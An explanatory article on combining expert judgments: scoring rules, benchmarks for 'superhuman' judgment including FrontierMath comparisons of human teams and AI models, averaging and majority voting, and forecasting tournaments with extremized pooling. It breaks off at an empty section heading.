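# Can combining the best specialists in each field produce superhuman judgment?

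## What would count as superhuman judgment?

Combining expert judgment means drawing one answer from the knowledge of several specialists. Hospitals do this when a panel of doctors reviews a cancer case, weather services when they average several forecasts, and governments when they convene scientific committees. Statisticians, psychologists and economists have studied the practice for more than a century and found that a combined answer is sometimes better than every contributor's own answer and sometimes worse than the best one. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made the subject more pressing because they learn from text written by specialists in every field. Whether such a system can produce better judgments than all of those specialists depends partly on what combining their knowledge can achieve.

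Specialists' knowledge can be combined in several ways. Pooling merges the final answers of several people or models into one by a fixed rule, such as an average or a majority vote among five doctors on a diagnosis. Routing sends each question to the specialist most likely to know the answer, such as a question about a rash to a dermatologist. Composition joins facts or steps that different specialists know into a conclusion none of them could reach alone. For example, one doctor may know which drug a patient took abroad, while another knows how that drug affects the kidneys.

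The word "superhuman" has no settled meaning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to models that exceed average human accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a far stricter test for superintelligence: performing intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can perform. A system could pass the first test and fall far short of the second. A claim of superhuman judgment therefore needs a way of scoring judgments and a named human standard for comparison.

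### Scoring a judgment

A judgment here is an answer or a probability that someone can later score. This leaves out much of what people usually call judgment, such as taste or moral wisdom, because no later event settles who was right. For questions with a single correct answer, the score is the share answered correctly.

Probabilities need a different rule, and the most common is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so that is a useful baseline for a forecaster who adds no information. Researchers average the score over many forecasts because a single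 good score may be luck. Later sections use it to compare human forecasters with each other and with AI systems.

The rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely, and says so, expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.20, which is worse.

Two judges are independent when learning that one is wrong does not change the chance that the other is wrong. The correlation between their errors measures how much they tend to err together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err on the same questions. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of questions. Both are wrong on 4% of questions if they are independent, 12% if the correlation is 0.5, and 20% if it is 1, in which case the second judge adds nothing.

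Log-odds are a way of writing probabilities that lets independent pieces of evidence be added together. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, has log-odds of about 1.39. If two experts both start at 50% and each finds a different, independent clue that raises their estimate to 80%, someone with both clues would add 1.39 to 1.39 and get odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. A plain average of the two estimates gives 80%, which would be right only if both experts had found the same clue.

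### Five bars

Five human standards recur in research on groups, here in rough order of difficulty.

1. The average expert: the mean score of the individuals in the group.
2. The best member in advance: the person whom earlier records would pick out before the questions arrive.
3. The best member in hindsight: whoever turns out to have the top score.
4. The best working team: the strongest group of specialists who can talk, divide the work and check one another.
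5. The full-information benchmark: the judgment of an ideal reasoner who knew everything that all the experts know.

The best member in hindsight beats the best member in advance partly through luck. Suppose ten experts each get 70% of questions right in the long run. On a test of twenty questions, the top scorer among them will on average get 17 right, or 85%. Nobody could have hired an 85% expert beforehand, because all ten have the same long-run accuracy of 70%. A method that scores below the best member in hindsight may therefore still be the best one available before the results are known.

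Only evidence can show where the working team ranks, because teams sometimes perform worse than their best members. The full-information benchmark ranks highest for a mathematical reason, which is that an ideal reasoner cannot do worse on average by knowing more.

*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) calls a forecaster who meets that last bar the omniscient expert. This expert sees all the evidence that the individual experts saw and knows how the pieces of evidence relate to each other and to the event. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) gives a formula for the ideal forecast, using a model in which many small influences add up to a total and the event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster sees some of the influences. If x is the sum of the influences that at least one forecaster has seen, and δ is the share of the total variation that those influences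 account for, the ideal forecast is Φ(x / √(1 − δ)), where Φ is the function that turns a position on the bell curve into a probability. With x = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, the ideal forecast is Φ(1), or 84%. It is still uncertain because a quarter of the variation comes from influences that nobody in the group has seen, which no method of combining their knowledge can recover.

This standard may be unfair to a group if whoever combines its forecasts sees only the experts' final probabilities and not their evidence. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) places another standard between the best expert and the omniscient one. It is an ideal reasoner who sees only the reports but knows how the experts' evidence is related. If two experts both report 80%, and the reasoner knows that they only sometimes share a clue, it would settle on a probability between 80% and 94%.

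*Robust Forecast Aggregation* considers the objection that the omniscient standard is too hard. It finds that an aggregator who does not know how the experts' evidence is related can also fall far short of the easier standard, the reports-only reasoner. In the worst case, no fixed rule can guarantee to come closer than 0.25 to that reasoner in squared error, and always answering 50% already guarantees 0.25. These worst cases are contrived. A later section gives the simplest, in which two experts know nothing useful separately and everything together. Real groups' forecasts are usually easier to combine, but the result explains why researchers who study pooling spend so much effort on what experts have in common.

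### The union score

Reports about groups often also give the union score, which is the share of questions that at least one member gets right, whether or not anyone can tell which member. A group can have a high union score even if its members know nothing about the subject. Suppose eight such people guess at random on a test with four options per question. Each scores about 25%. The chance that all eight miss a given question is 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 10%, so their union score is about 90%. No method of combining their guesses into one answer would average above 25%.

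A group can achieve its union score only if it can recognise the right answer once a member has produced it. It can do this for a formal proof, which a computer can check, or a password, which either opens the file or does not. For a diagnosis or a forecast, recognising the right answer is most of the difficulty.

### The FrontierMath competition

Whether a system counts as superhuman depends heavily on the bar chosen, as a 2025 event shows. FrontierMath is a set of original, very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. To measure human performance on it, Epoch AI brought about forty strong mathematicians to MIT, some with doctorates and some undergraduates with excellent competition records, and split them into eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours, internet access and no AI tools. Of the 23 problems, seven were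 general and sixteen were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading model on FrontierMath, tried the same problems and solved five.

| Human standard | Human score | o4-mini-medium, at 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | above |
| Best single team | about 26% | below |
| Epoch AI's own estimate of human performance | 20–30% | within the range |
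| Union score of all eight teams | about 35% | below |

The model beat the average team but solved about one problem fewer than the best team, so whether it counts as superhuman depends on which team it is compared with. With only 23 problems, one answer changes a score by more than four percentage points, and Epoch AI treated the model and the average team as roughly level. The competition did not measure individuals, a team picked in advance, or anything like the full-information benchmark.

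Both ends of the human range have a known bias. None of the eight teams had experts in all four advanced fields, so the 19% average understates what a properly staffed team could do. The 35% union score overstates it, because it counts eight human attempts at each problem, while the model had one. If every team had an independent 19% chance on every problem, the union score would be about 81%. The much lower actual score indicates that the teams mostly solved the same problems.

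Epoch AI also estimated that humans would score 30–50% on the whole of FrontierMath, adjusting for its easier mix of problems. The same adjustment would have given o4-mini-medium about 37% on the full set, but it scored 19%. Epoch AI doubts the method for this reason.

AI systems gain from union scoring just as people do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) reports that o4-mini solved 33% of the problems at least once in twenty runs. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten problems to five systems. Between them, the systems solved all ten, while the best single system solved nine and GPT-6 Astra, queried directly, solved seven.

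General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* mistakenly uses the 35% as a committee score. The paper puts people and AI models on one scale of capability, with domain experts at 2.54, GPT-5 at 2.81, committees of domain experts at 2.97 and top individual performers at 4.53. It defines a committee score as a majority vote or an average team score, but the 35% it uses for FrontierMath is neither; the average team score was 19%. The committee level is based on only two figures, so with one of them wrong, the finding that expert committees scored above GPT-5 deserves little weight.

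These scores are now out of date. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the main part of the original test, which is the top of the estimated human range. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a second version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores from before and after that release are therefore not directly comparable, though the trend is clearly upward. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, whose problems can take a specialist days. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol from an evaluation that Epoch AI ran on 29 September.

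Test builders have responded by making tests that go beyond what people can do. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends, among other things, using problems that people have tried and failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) does this with 68 questions from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other systems scored zero. Even 3% is superhuman in the sense that no person had solved any of the problems when they were chosen, whereas a score of 90% on an ordinary exam may not be.

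### Breadth and depth

Superhuman breadth means expert-level performance in every field at once, while superhuman depth means doing better than the best specialist in that specialist's own field. It is easy to mistake one for the other on a test that mixes fields. Suppose four specialists each answer 80% of questions in their own field and 30% in the other three. On a test that covers all four fields equally, each of them scores 42.5%. A system that answers 70% in every field beats all four people overall, yet loses to the specialist in each field. If each question were routed to the right specialist, the four together would score 80% and beat the system, so good organisation can match breadth. Against a system that scores 90% in every field, routing would not be enough, and the specialists would have to improve on their individual scores through pooling or composition.

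A widely used scale by Morris and colleagues rates how well a system performs a task separately from how many tasks it can do. As *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises it, a system is competent at a task if it outperforms 50% of people, expert at 90%, virtuoso at 99% and superhuman if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else. The version of the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts the protein-structure program AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish in the same narrow category. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose criticism appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), object that the scale sorts systems only into "narrow" and "general", and propose five grades of breadth instead. The objection is sound for current models,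 which fit neither label. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes them as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and reserves "superintelligence" for systems superhuman across virtually all domains.

In mathematics, AI models had breadth before they had depth. At the time of the 2025 competition, Epoch AI considered models far more knowledgeable than any human mathematician, yet they scored only level with an average team on problems chosen to test reasoning more than background knowledge. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, has since counted dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved within a few months, and judges the systems superhuman at this kind of work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open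 problem in mathematics.

AI models do less well at other kinds of work. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of its general capability index.

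## When does an average of several experts beat the best one?

The simplest way to pool numerical answers is to average them. Interest in the method goes back to a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where butchers, farmers and others guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton analysed the 787 usable guesses in *Nature* in 1907. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used Galton's papers to correct some slips in the published figures. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, the median guess was 1,208 pounds, and the mean was exactly 1,197. Individual guesses varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 62 pounds.

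Even in this competition, the most famous success of averaging, the mean only tied with the person who turned out to be the best guesser. The winner's guess was also 1,197.

### The error identity

Suppose several experts estimate a quantity whose true value is θ. Call each expert's answer xᵢ and the average of all the answers c. The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the experts minus the variance of their answers:

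(c − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − c)²

To derive this, split each expert's error into the difference between that expert's answer and the average, xᵢ − c, and the error of the average itself, c − θ. Squaring the sum gives (xᵢ − c)² + 2(xᵢ − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)². The middle term averages to zero across the group because differences from an average add up to zero. The average squared error is therefore the variance plus (c − θ)², and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the identity. It is widely known as the diversity prediction theorem of the social scientist Scott Page, who writes it in his lecture slides as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity".

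Variance is never negative, so the squared error of the average estimate is never larger than the experts' mean squared error, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. This holds for every question, even if none of the experts knows anything about the subject. But the identity has no term for the best expert's error, and the average can be more or less accurate than that expert's estimate. In the three cases below, the true value is 100.

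| Answers | Average | Error of the average | Best member's error | Average squared error | Variance of the answers | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 110, 130 | 106.7 | 6.7 | 10 | 467 | 422 | 44 |
| 102, 130, 140 | 124 | 24 | 2 | 835 | 259 | 576 |
| 40, 110, 130 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 10 | 1,533 | 1,489 | 44 |

In the first case one expert guessed too low and two guessed too high, so their errors partly cancelled and the average beat all of them. In the second case everyone guessed too high. An average always lies between the lowest and highest answers, so here it had to be worse than the lowest answer, which was the best.

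The third case differs from the first only in its lowest answer, which is 40 instead of 80. The variance more than triples, but the average squared error rises by exactly the same amount, so the average answer is as far from the truth as in the first case. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, warn against concluding from the identity that more diversity guarantees less error, because changing the variance of the answers also changes the individual errors. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) also criticises the use of this identity, along with a separate claim by Page and a co-author that diverse groups can outperform able ones.

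In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) call it "bracketing" when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. If estimates are scored by the size of their miss, averaging two on the same side gives a miss exactly equal to the mean of the two judges' misses. Averaging two that bracket the truth gives a smaller miss than that mean, though the better judge may still be closer. If one judge is 10 too low and the other 20 too high, their average is 5 too high and beats both. If the second judge is 40 too high, the average is 15 too high and the first judge does better. The average of two bracketing estimates beats the better judge only when the larger miss is less than three times the smaller one.

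### Two experts over many questions

Luck matters a lot on a single question, so it is more useful to compare experts over many questions. Suppose experts A and B make independent errors that average out to zero in the long run, with variances V_A and V_B, and that A is the better of the two. Variances of independent errors add, and halving an error divides its variance by four, so the equal average of the two experts has an error variance of (V_A + V_B) / 4. This is smaller than V_A only if V_B is less than three times V_A.

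The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is roughly the size of a typical miss, so B's typical miss must be less than about 1.73 times A's for the average to beat A. If A typically misses by 10 and B by 15, their average typically misses by 9.0, which is better than A alone. If B typically misses by 20, the average typically misses by 11.2, which is worse than A alone.

The condition becomes easier to meet as more experts join. If A is one of n independent experts and the others all have the same larger variance, the average beats A as long as that variance is less than n + 1 times A's. In a group of ten, the average would still beat A even if the other nine each had a typical error up to 3.3 times as large as A's. Correlated errors lower this limit, often greatly.

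If all the experts are biased equally far in the same direction, the bias adds the same amount to A's squared error and to that of the average, so it doesn't change which is more accurate. But if A is unbiased and everyone else leans in one direction, the average can be less accurate than A no matter how many experts join.

Unequal weights can prevent a weak expert from spoiling the average, provided that someone knows how accurate each expert is. For independent, unbiased experts, the best weights are inversely proportional to the error variances. The variance of the weighted average is then

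1 / (1/V_A + 1/V_B)

Because 1/V_B is positive, the denominator is larger than 1/V_A, so the result is smaller than V_A. The same argument applies to any number of experts, so this weighted average never does worse than the best of them. Even a poor expert improves the average if their weight is small enough. With typical misses of 10 for A and 20 for B, A gets a weight of 80% and B gets 20%. The weighted average then typically misses by 8.9, compared with 10 for A alone and 11.2 for the equal average.

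In practice, people have to estimate the variances from past results, and bad estimates can reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it. In *Modeling Expertise in Group Decisions*, Klein and Sprenger (2015) look for conditions under which unequal weights still help when information about expertise is incomplete or distorted. They also note that the plain average is often surprisingly reliable.

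### Majority votes

For questions with two possible answers, a majority vote takes the place of the average. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that the judges vote independently and that each has the same probability of being right. If that probability is above 50%, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and with enough judges the majority is almost certain to be right. If it is below 50%, every addition makes the majority worse. (The number of judges should be odd, to avoid ties.)

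If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that exactly three are right is 30.9%, exactly four 36.0%, and all five 16.8%. The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, almost 14 percentage points more often than any single judge.

| Number of judges | Majority correct, if each judge is right 70% of the time | Majority correct, if each judge is right 40% of the time |
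|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all judges are equally good, so it does not cover a group with one outstanding member. In a majority vote among three independent judges, the other two change the best judge's verdict only when they both vote against it. This helps when the best judge is wrong and hurts when the best judge is right. It helps more often than it hurts if the two weaker judges' odds of being right, multiplied together, are greater than the best judge's odds.

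Suppose the best of three judges is right 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the other two are each right 80% of the time, their odds are 4 to 1 each. These multiply to 16, which is more than 9, so the majority beats the best judge and is right 92.8% of the time. If the other two are each right 70% of the time, their odds of 2.33 to 1 multiply to 5.4, which is less than 9. The majority is then right only 86.8% of the time, and the group would do better to let the best judge decide.

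### Means, medians and scales

Even when the experts are good, one wild answer can ruin their mean, but it barely moves the median. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that Galton's median would have been the same if a few of the low guesses had been zero or a few of the high ones a million pounds. The median is also at least as accurate as half the group on every question, because if it is too low, everyone below it is at least as far off, and if it is too high, so is everyone above it.

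A mean also depends on the scale. Dietrich and List give the example of earthquakes, whose severity experts can measure on a linear or a logarithmic scale. The two scales can give different averages, so if the choice between them is arbitrary, the average is too. Celsius and Fahrenheit don't have this problem, because averaging temperatures in Celsius and then converting to Fahrenheit gives the same result as converting first. Probabilities do have it. The plain average of 50% and 99% is 74.5%, but averaging their log-odds gives about 91%.

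Averaging can also produce inconsistent estimates of connected quantities, even when each expert's estimates are consistent. In an example from Dietrich and List, three economists make consistent forecasts of output per worker, the number of workers and GDP, which is the product of the other two. Their average forecasts are €103,000 per worker and 30 million workers, which would imply a GDP of €3,090 billion, but their average GDP forecast is about €3,016 billion. Taking medians leads to the same problem.

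### How often real crowds beat their best member

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari tested averaging on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists have predicted figures such as GDP, unemployment and inflation every quarter since 1968. They treated each prediction of one figure for one quarter as a separate contest, which gave them 15,455 contests, typically with about 35 economists each. The mean forecast beat every participant in 1.5% of the contests, and the median in 2.6%.

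| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Winner of each contest | 15% |
| Mean or median of the group | about 20% |
| Economist picked at random | about 22% |
| Standard statistical forecasting model | 31% |

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari conclude that crowds owe their reputation for accuracy largely to selective attention to successes like Galton's. They describe three experiments in which people guessed the number of candies in a jar, the length of a strip of paper and the number of pages in a book. The crowd's estimates were off by 16.5%, 1.8% and 28.4%, while the best individual guess was off by 2% or less each time.

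The winner of a single contest is identified in hindsight and wins partly through luck. Even if 35 economists were equally skilled, unbiased and independent, with errors that followed a bell curve, their mean would beat every one of them in only about one contest in six. The real figure, 1.5%, is far lower, and shared errors are a likely reason.

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari also argue that cancelling errors cannot explain why crowds are accurate. They found that groups whose forecasts were lopsided did no worse than groups whose forecasts were symmetrical. The test is weak because lopsided errors can still cancel. Galton's guesses, for example, were lopsided, and their mean was exactly right.

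Averages compare much better with individuals over many questions than on a single one. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, put 1,000 questions from 50 subjects to about 1,700 online workers, most of whom were not experts. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for the others. On single questions, it ranked at about the 66th percentile of individual answers for numerical questions and the 60th for the others. Over all twenty questions in a subject, the crowd ranked at about the 86th or 87th percentile. People who beat the crowd on one question usually did worse than it on others, while the crowd was consistently fairly good.

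This gain was smaller when some people were reliably better than others. When participants estimated shop prices, few stayed ahead from question to question, and the crowd rose by 32 percentile points between single questions and the whole subject. When they estimated the populations of countries, the crowd rose by only 13 points, because a group of knowledgeable people consistently beat it. A specialist facing a crowd of amateurs is in the same position as those knowledgeable people.

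Small groups can get most of the benefit of averaging. According to the blog post *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, 16% of individuals in a 2004 contest to predict the results of games scored better than the average group of five, and only 5% scored better than the average group of ten.

### Choosing the best member in advance

The most accurate expert can be identified only in hindsight, so the practical alternative to averaging is to follow whoever has the best record so far. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, compared the two approaches on 40 sets of estimates from laboratory studies and on forecasts of six economic indicators from the same survey of economists. The table shows how much lower each method's error was than the average individual's.

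| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Person who did best last time | 12% | 15% |
| Person with the best record overall | 25% | 10% |

The average did better than the latest winner in 35 of the 40 laboratory sets, and better than the person with the best overall record in 27. For the economic forecasts, it beat the latest winner on five of the six indicators and the overall leader on all six. This kind of average almost never beats the winner of a contest, but it usually beats the person a sensible observer would have picked beforehand. In the other 13 laboratory sets, the overall leader did at least as well as the average, which shows that a long record can sometimes identify real skill. *The wisdom of select crowds* (Mannes and colleagues, 2014) also reports that averaging often beats the member whom others see as most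 knowledgeable.

*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It compares a weighted average with one member drawn at random, allowing the draw to favour people with better records. It finds that unless the best member can be picked with certainty, the average almost always has the lower expected squared error, even if the members are biased. The paper also reanalyses an experiment in which researchers had deliberately made sports bettors more biased. The bettors' average was not very accurate, but it still beat the individuals.

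In the earlier example of two experts, A typically misses by 10 and B by 20, so the squared error averages 100 for A, 400 for B and 125 for the equal-weight average of their estimates. Anyone who knew that A was better should therefore follow A. But B's errors are so much larger that someone who is unsure has to pick A about 92% of the time to do better than the average. If the errors follow a bell curve, choosing whoever came closer on one past question picks A only 70% of the time. It takes five past questions to pass 92%, even though B's typical error is twice A's. Among dozens of professionals with similar skill, a useful record would have to be far longer.

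One good result can be a poor guide to an expert's later accuracy. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005. Mannes and colleagues recount that in the next six months, Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th for GDP growth and 32nd for inflation.

Without track records, people tend to judge expertise by confidence or talkativeness, which are poor guides. Choosing a single expert works better when differences in skill are large and obvious. If someone has a cardiac arrest in a restaurant, the other diners should look for a doctor rather than average their own opinions. Choosing also works when an expert can prove the answer to the others.

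People tend to choose an expert even when averaging would serve them better, partly because they misunderstand what averaging does. Mannes and colleagues described five forecasters to 96 adults. The best was off by 10 on average, the next by 20, and so on up to 50 for the worst. Of the 96 adults, 67 said the average of all five forecasts would be off by 30, which is the error of the average forecaster. If the five were unbiased and independent, with errors that followed a bell curve, the average would be off by about 15, which is worse than the best forecaster but better than the other four.

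Mannes and colleagues also paid 80 students to predict interest rates over 24 periods using forecasts from 11 real economists. Half of the students could follow either one economist or the average of all 11, and they chose a single economist 80% of the time. The other half could also average any smaller group. Always using the average of all 11 would have beaten eight of the economists, and only 16 of the 80 students did better.

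## How much do forecasting tournaments gain by pooling?

Surveys of economists show how much plain averaging can help, but not whether training, teamwork or a better pooling formula would help more, because nobody assigned the economists to different ways of working. A tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 made that comparison possible. It was sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for hundreds of questions about world politics, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Most questions concerned events between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers avoided questions with near-certain answers.

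The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), it recruited thousands of volunteers online. They were mostly American men, their average age was forty, and more than half had postgraduate training.

### Training, teams and markets

*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) describes the project's early experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 forecasters to one of three kinds of training (none, probability or scenarios) and one of four ways of working. Some people worked alone. Others worked alone but could see their group's answers. A third set traded in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability.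 The rest joined online teams of 15 to 20 people, who had to explain their forecasts to one another. Because the assignment was random, differences in accuracy between the groups should come from the training and the working method rather than from the kind of person who would choose them.

Both kinds of training improved accuracy, although they took only about an hour. The probability course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for common biases. Kokotajlo reports that trained volunteers were more accurate than untrained ones in all four years. They also made more forecasts per question, so part of their advantage may have come from updating more often.

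Seeing other people's forecasts also helped, even though it could have led people to copy one another's mistakes. Teams and markets both did better than averages of people working alone. Whether teams beat markets depended on the pooling formula. Teams did worse than markets when the researchers simply averaged their members' forecasts, but did best of all when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and stronger forecasters, then made the result more extreme.

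Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's later estimates for each step, which appear to be reductions in the Brier score. The last column of the table multiplies these estimates, so it is only a rough guide.

| Method | Reported gain | Error, if the plain average is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of people working alone | – | 100 |
| Ordinary teams | about 10% better than the plain average | 90 |
| Prediction markets | about 20% better than ordinary teams | 72 |
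| Teams of superforecasters | 15–30% better than markets | 50–61 |

Tetlock also found that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals. If that figure and the 10% gain over the plain average describe the same teams and questions, averaging alone produced forecasts about 14% more accurate than the typical individual's. In that case, the later steps together gained considerably more than averaging did.

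### Selecting superforecasters

Each year the project picked the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams of their own for the following year. About 70% kept that status from one year to the next, and the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters. The economist who topped a newspaper's panel and then fell to 34th had been judged on a handful of figures over six months. A year of forecasts on many questions is a much better basis for choosing people in advance.

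Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But selection alone does not explain their teams' results, because the project also gave them able colleagues, special forums and a reputation to defend.

The project's pooled forecasts also beat a prediction market inside the intelligence community by 25–30%, even though the analysts trading there had classified information.

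### Did the pool beat its best members?

The best individual in the second year was a superforecaster named Doug Lorch, with a Brier score of 0.14. The project used Brier's original formula, which counts the errors on "yes" and "no" separately and so doubles the values described earlier. On the simpler scale, Lorch scored 0.07. A forecaster who was 92% sure of every answer and right 92% of the time would get about the same score. A middling participant scored 0.16 on this scale, equivalent to being 80% sure of every answer and right 80% of the time.

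Kokotajlo reports that the project's own pooled forecasts did at least as well as the best superforecasters. This is a much stronger result than the crowd of economists achieved, because the pooled forecasts were compared with the best of thousands of people, picked after the results were known. The project needed far more than a plain average to achieve this. Lorch's error was more than 60% lower than the official control group's, so a plain average of volunteers would easily have lost to Lorch.

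Metaculus, a public forecasting website, publishes a community prediction, which is the median of all users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports that this median has ranked among the top ten forecasters on the site over every two-year period since 2016. A few people usually beat it, but they would have been hard to identify in advance.

### Why pooled probabilities are too cautious

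The most useful step in the Good Judgment Project's formula was extremizing, which means moving a pooled probability further from the starting estimate. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains why this helps.

One reason is that probabilities cannot go above 100% or below 0%. If the evidence justifies 90%, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but can be 50 points too low, so random errors pull the mean toward 50%. The median largely avoids this problem, and arguably so does the mean of the log-odds.

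The other reason affects the median and the mean of the log-odds as well. Sensible forecasters stay closer to 50% when they know they are missing evidence. If half of a group knows nothing about an election and gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning, while the other half has good grounds for 90%, the mean is 70%. That is 20 points below the informed half's forecast, even though the uninformed half added no evidence against the candidate.

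Ungar and colleagues distinguish this personal ignorance from uncertainty that nobody can remove. Exchange rates are uncertain for everyone, so an expert can predict them little better than a reader of the *Wall Street Journal* can. The result of a rigged election in an obscure country may be uncertain only because most forecasters do not know the people who know it. Extremizing should help more with the election, because different forecasters may know different things about it.

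Giving more weight to people who said they knew the subject barely helped. People had some idea when they were ignorant but were poor judges of how much they knew compared with everyone else. Weighting by intelligence and knowledge tests gave the smallest gain of the methods the project tried.

### Three forecasters who all say 70%

Suppose three forecasters start from an even chance and each arrives at 70%. If they all read the same article, the pooled answer should be 70%. If each found a different, independent clue, their log-odds add up, as in the earlier example of two experts:

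1. A 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1, which is log-odds of about 0.85.
2. Three independent clues of that strength give log-odds of 3 × 0.85, or about 2.54.
3. That is odds of 12.7 to 1, or about 93%.

Real forecasters usually share some evidence but not all of it, so the answer lies somewhere in between. The logit pooling formula covers the whole range ("logit" is another name for log-odds):

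pooled log-odds = b + d × (average log-odds − b)

Here b is the log-odds of the starting estimate, and d sets how far to move away from it. When d is 1, the formula gives the plain average of the log-odds, which is right if the forecasters all have identical evidence. If their evidence is independent, the right value of d is the number of forecasters. When the starting estimate is 50%, b is zero, and the formula raises the geometric mean of the odds to the power d.

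A common choice for d is 1.73, the square root of 3. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived it in 2021 as the value with the best worst-case guarantee for large groups, under a condition that a later section explains. For three forecasters at 70%, it turns odds of 2.33 into 4.33, or about 81%. (Their method recommends a somewhat smaller value for groups as small as three.)

The next table shows what each answer would cost. It gives the expected Brier score of each forecast in the two extreme cases.

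| Pooled forecast | If all three had the same evidence | If their evidence was independent |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.119 |
| 81% | 0.223 | 0.081 |
| 93% | 0.262 | 0.068 |

Extremizing makes the forecast worse when the forecasters agree because they have the same evidence. Moving all the way to 93% then gives an expected score of 0.262, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The 81% forecast is a compromise that scores about 0.013 worse than the best answer in either case, whereas choosing the wrong one of 70% and 93% scores about 0.05 worse.

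Ungar and colleagues acknowledge that if all forecasts are identical, it may be best not to extremize at all. In a comment on Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021), Neyman similarly suggests that extremizing makes less sense when forecasts vary less, because the forecasters' information probably overlaps more.

The starting estimate can also reverse the direction of the correction. Suppose the average forecast is 45%. Extremizing from 50% with d = 1.73 lowers it to 41%. But if only 36% of such questions usually resolve as "yes", a forecast of 45% reflects evidence in favour of the event, and extremizing from 36% raises it to 52%.

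### How well extremizing works

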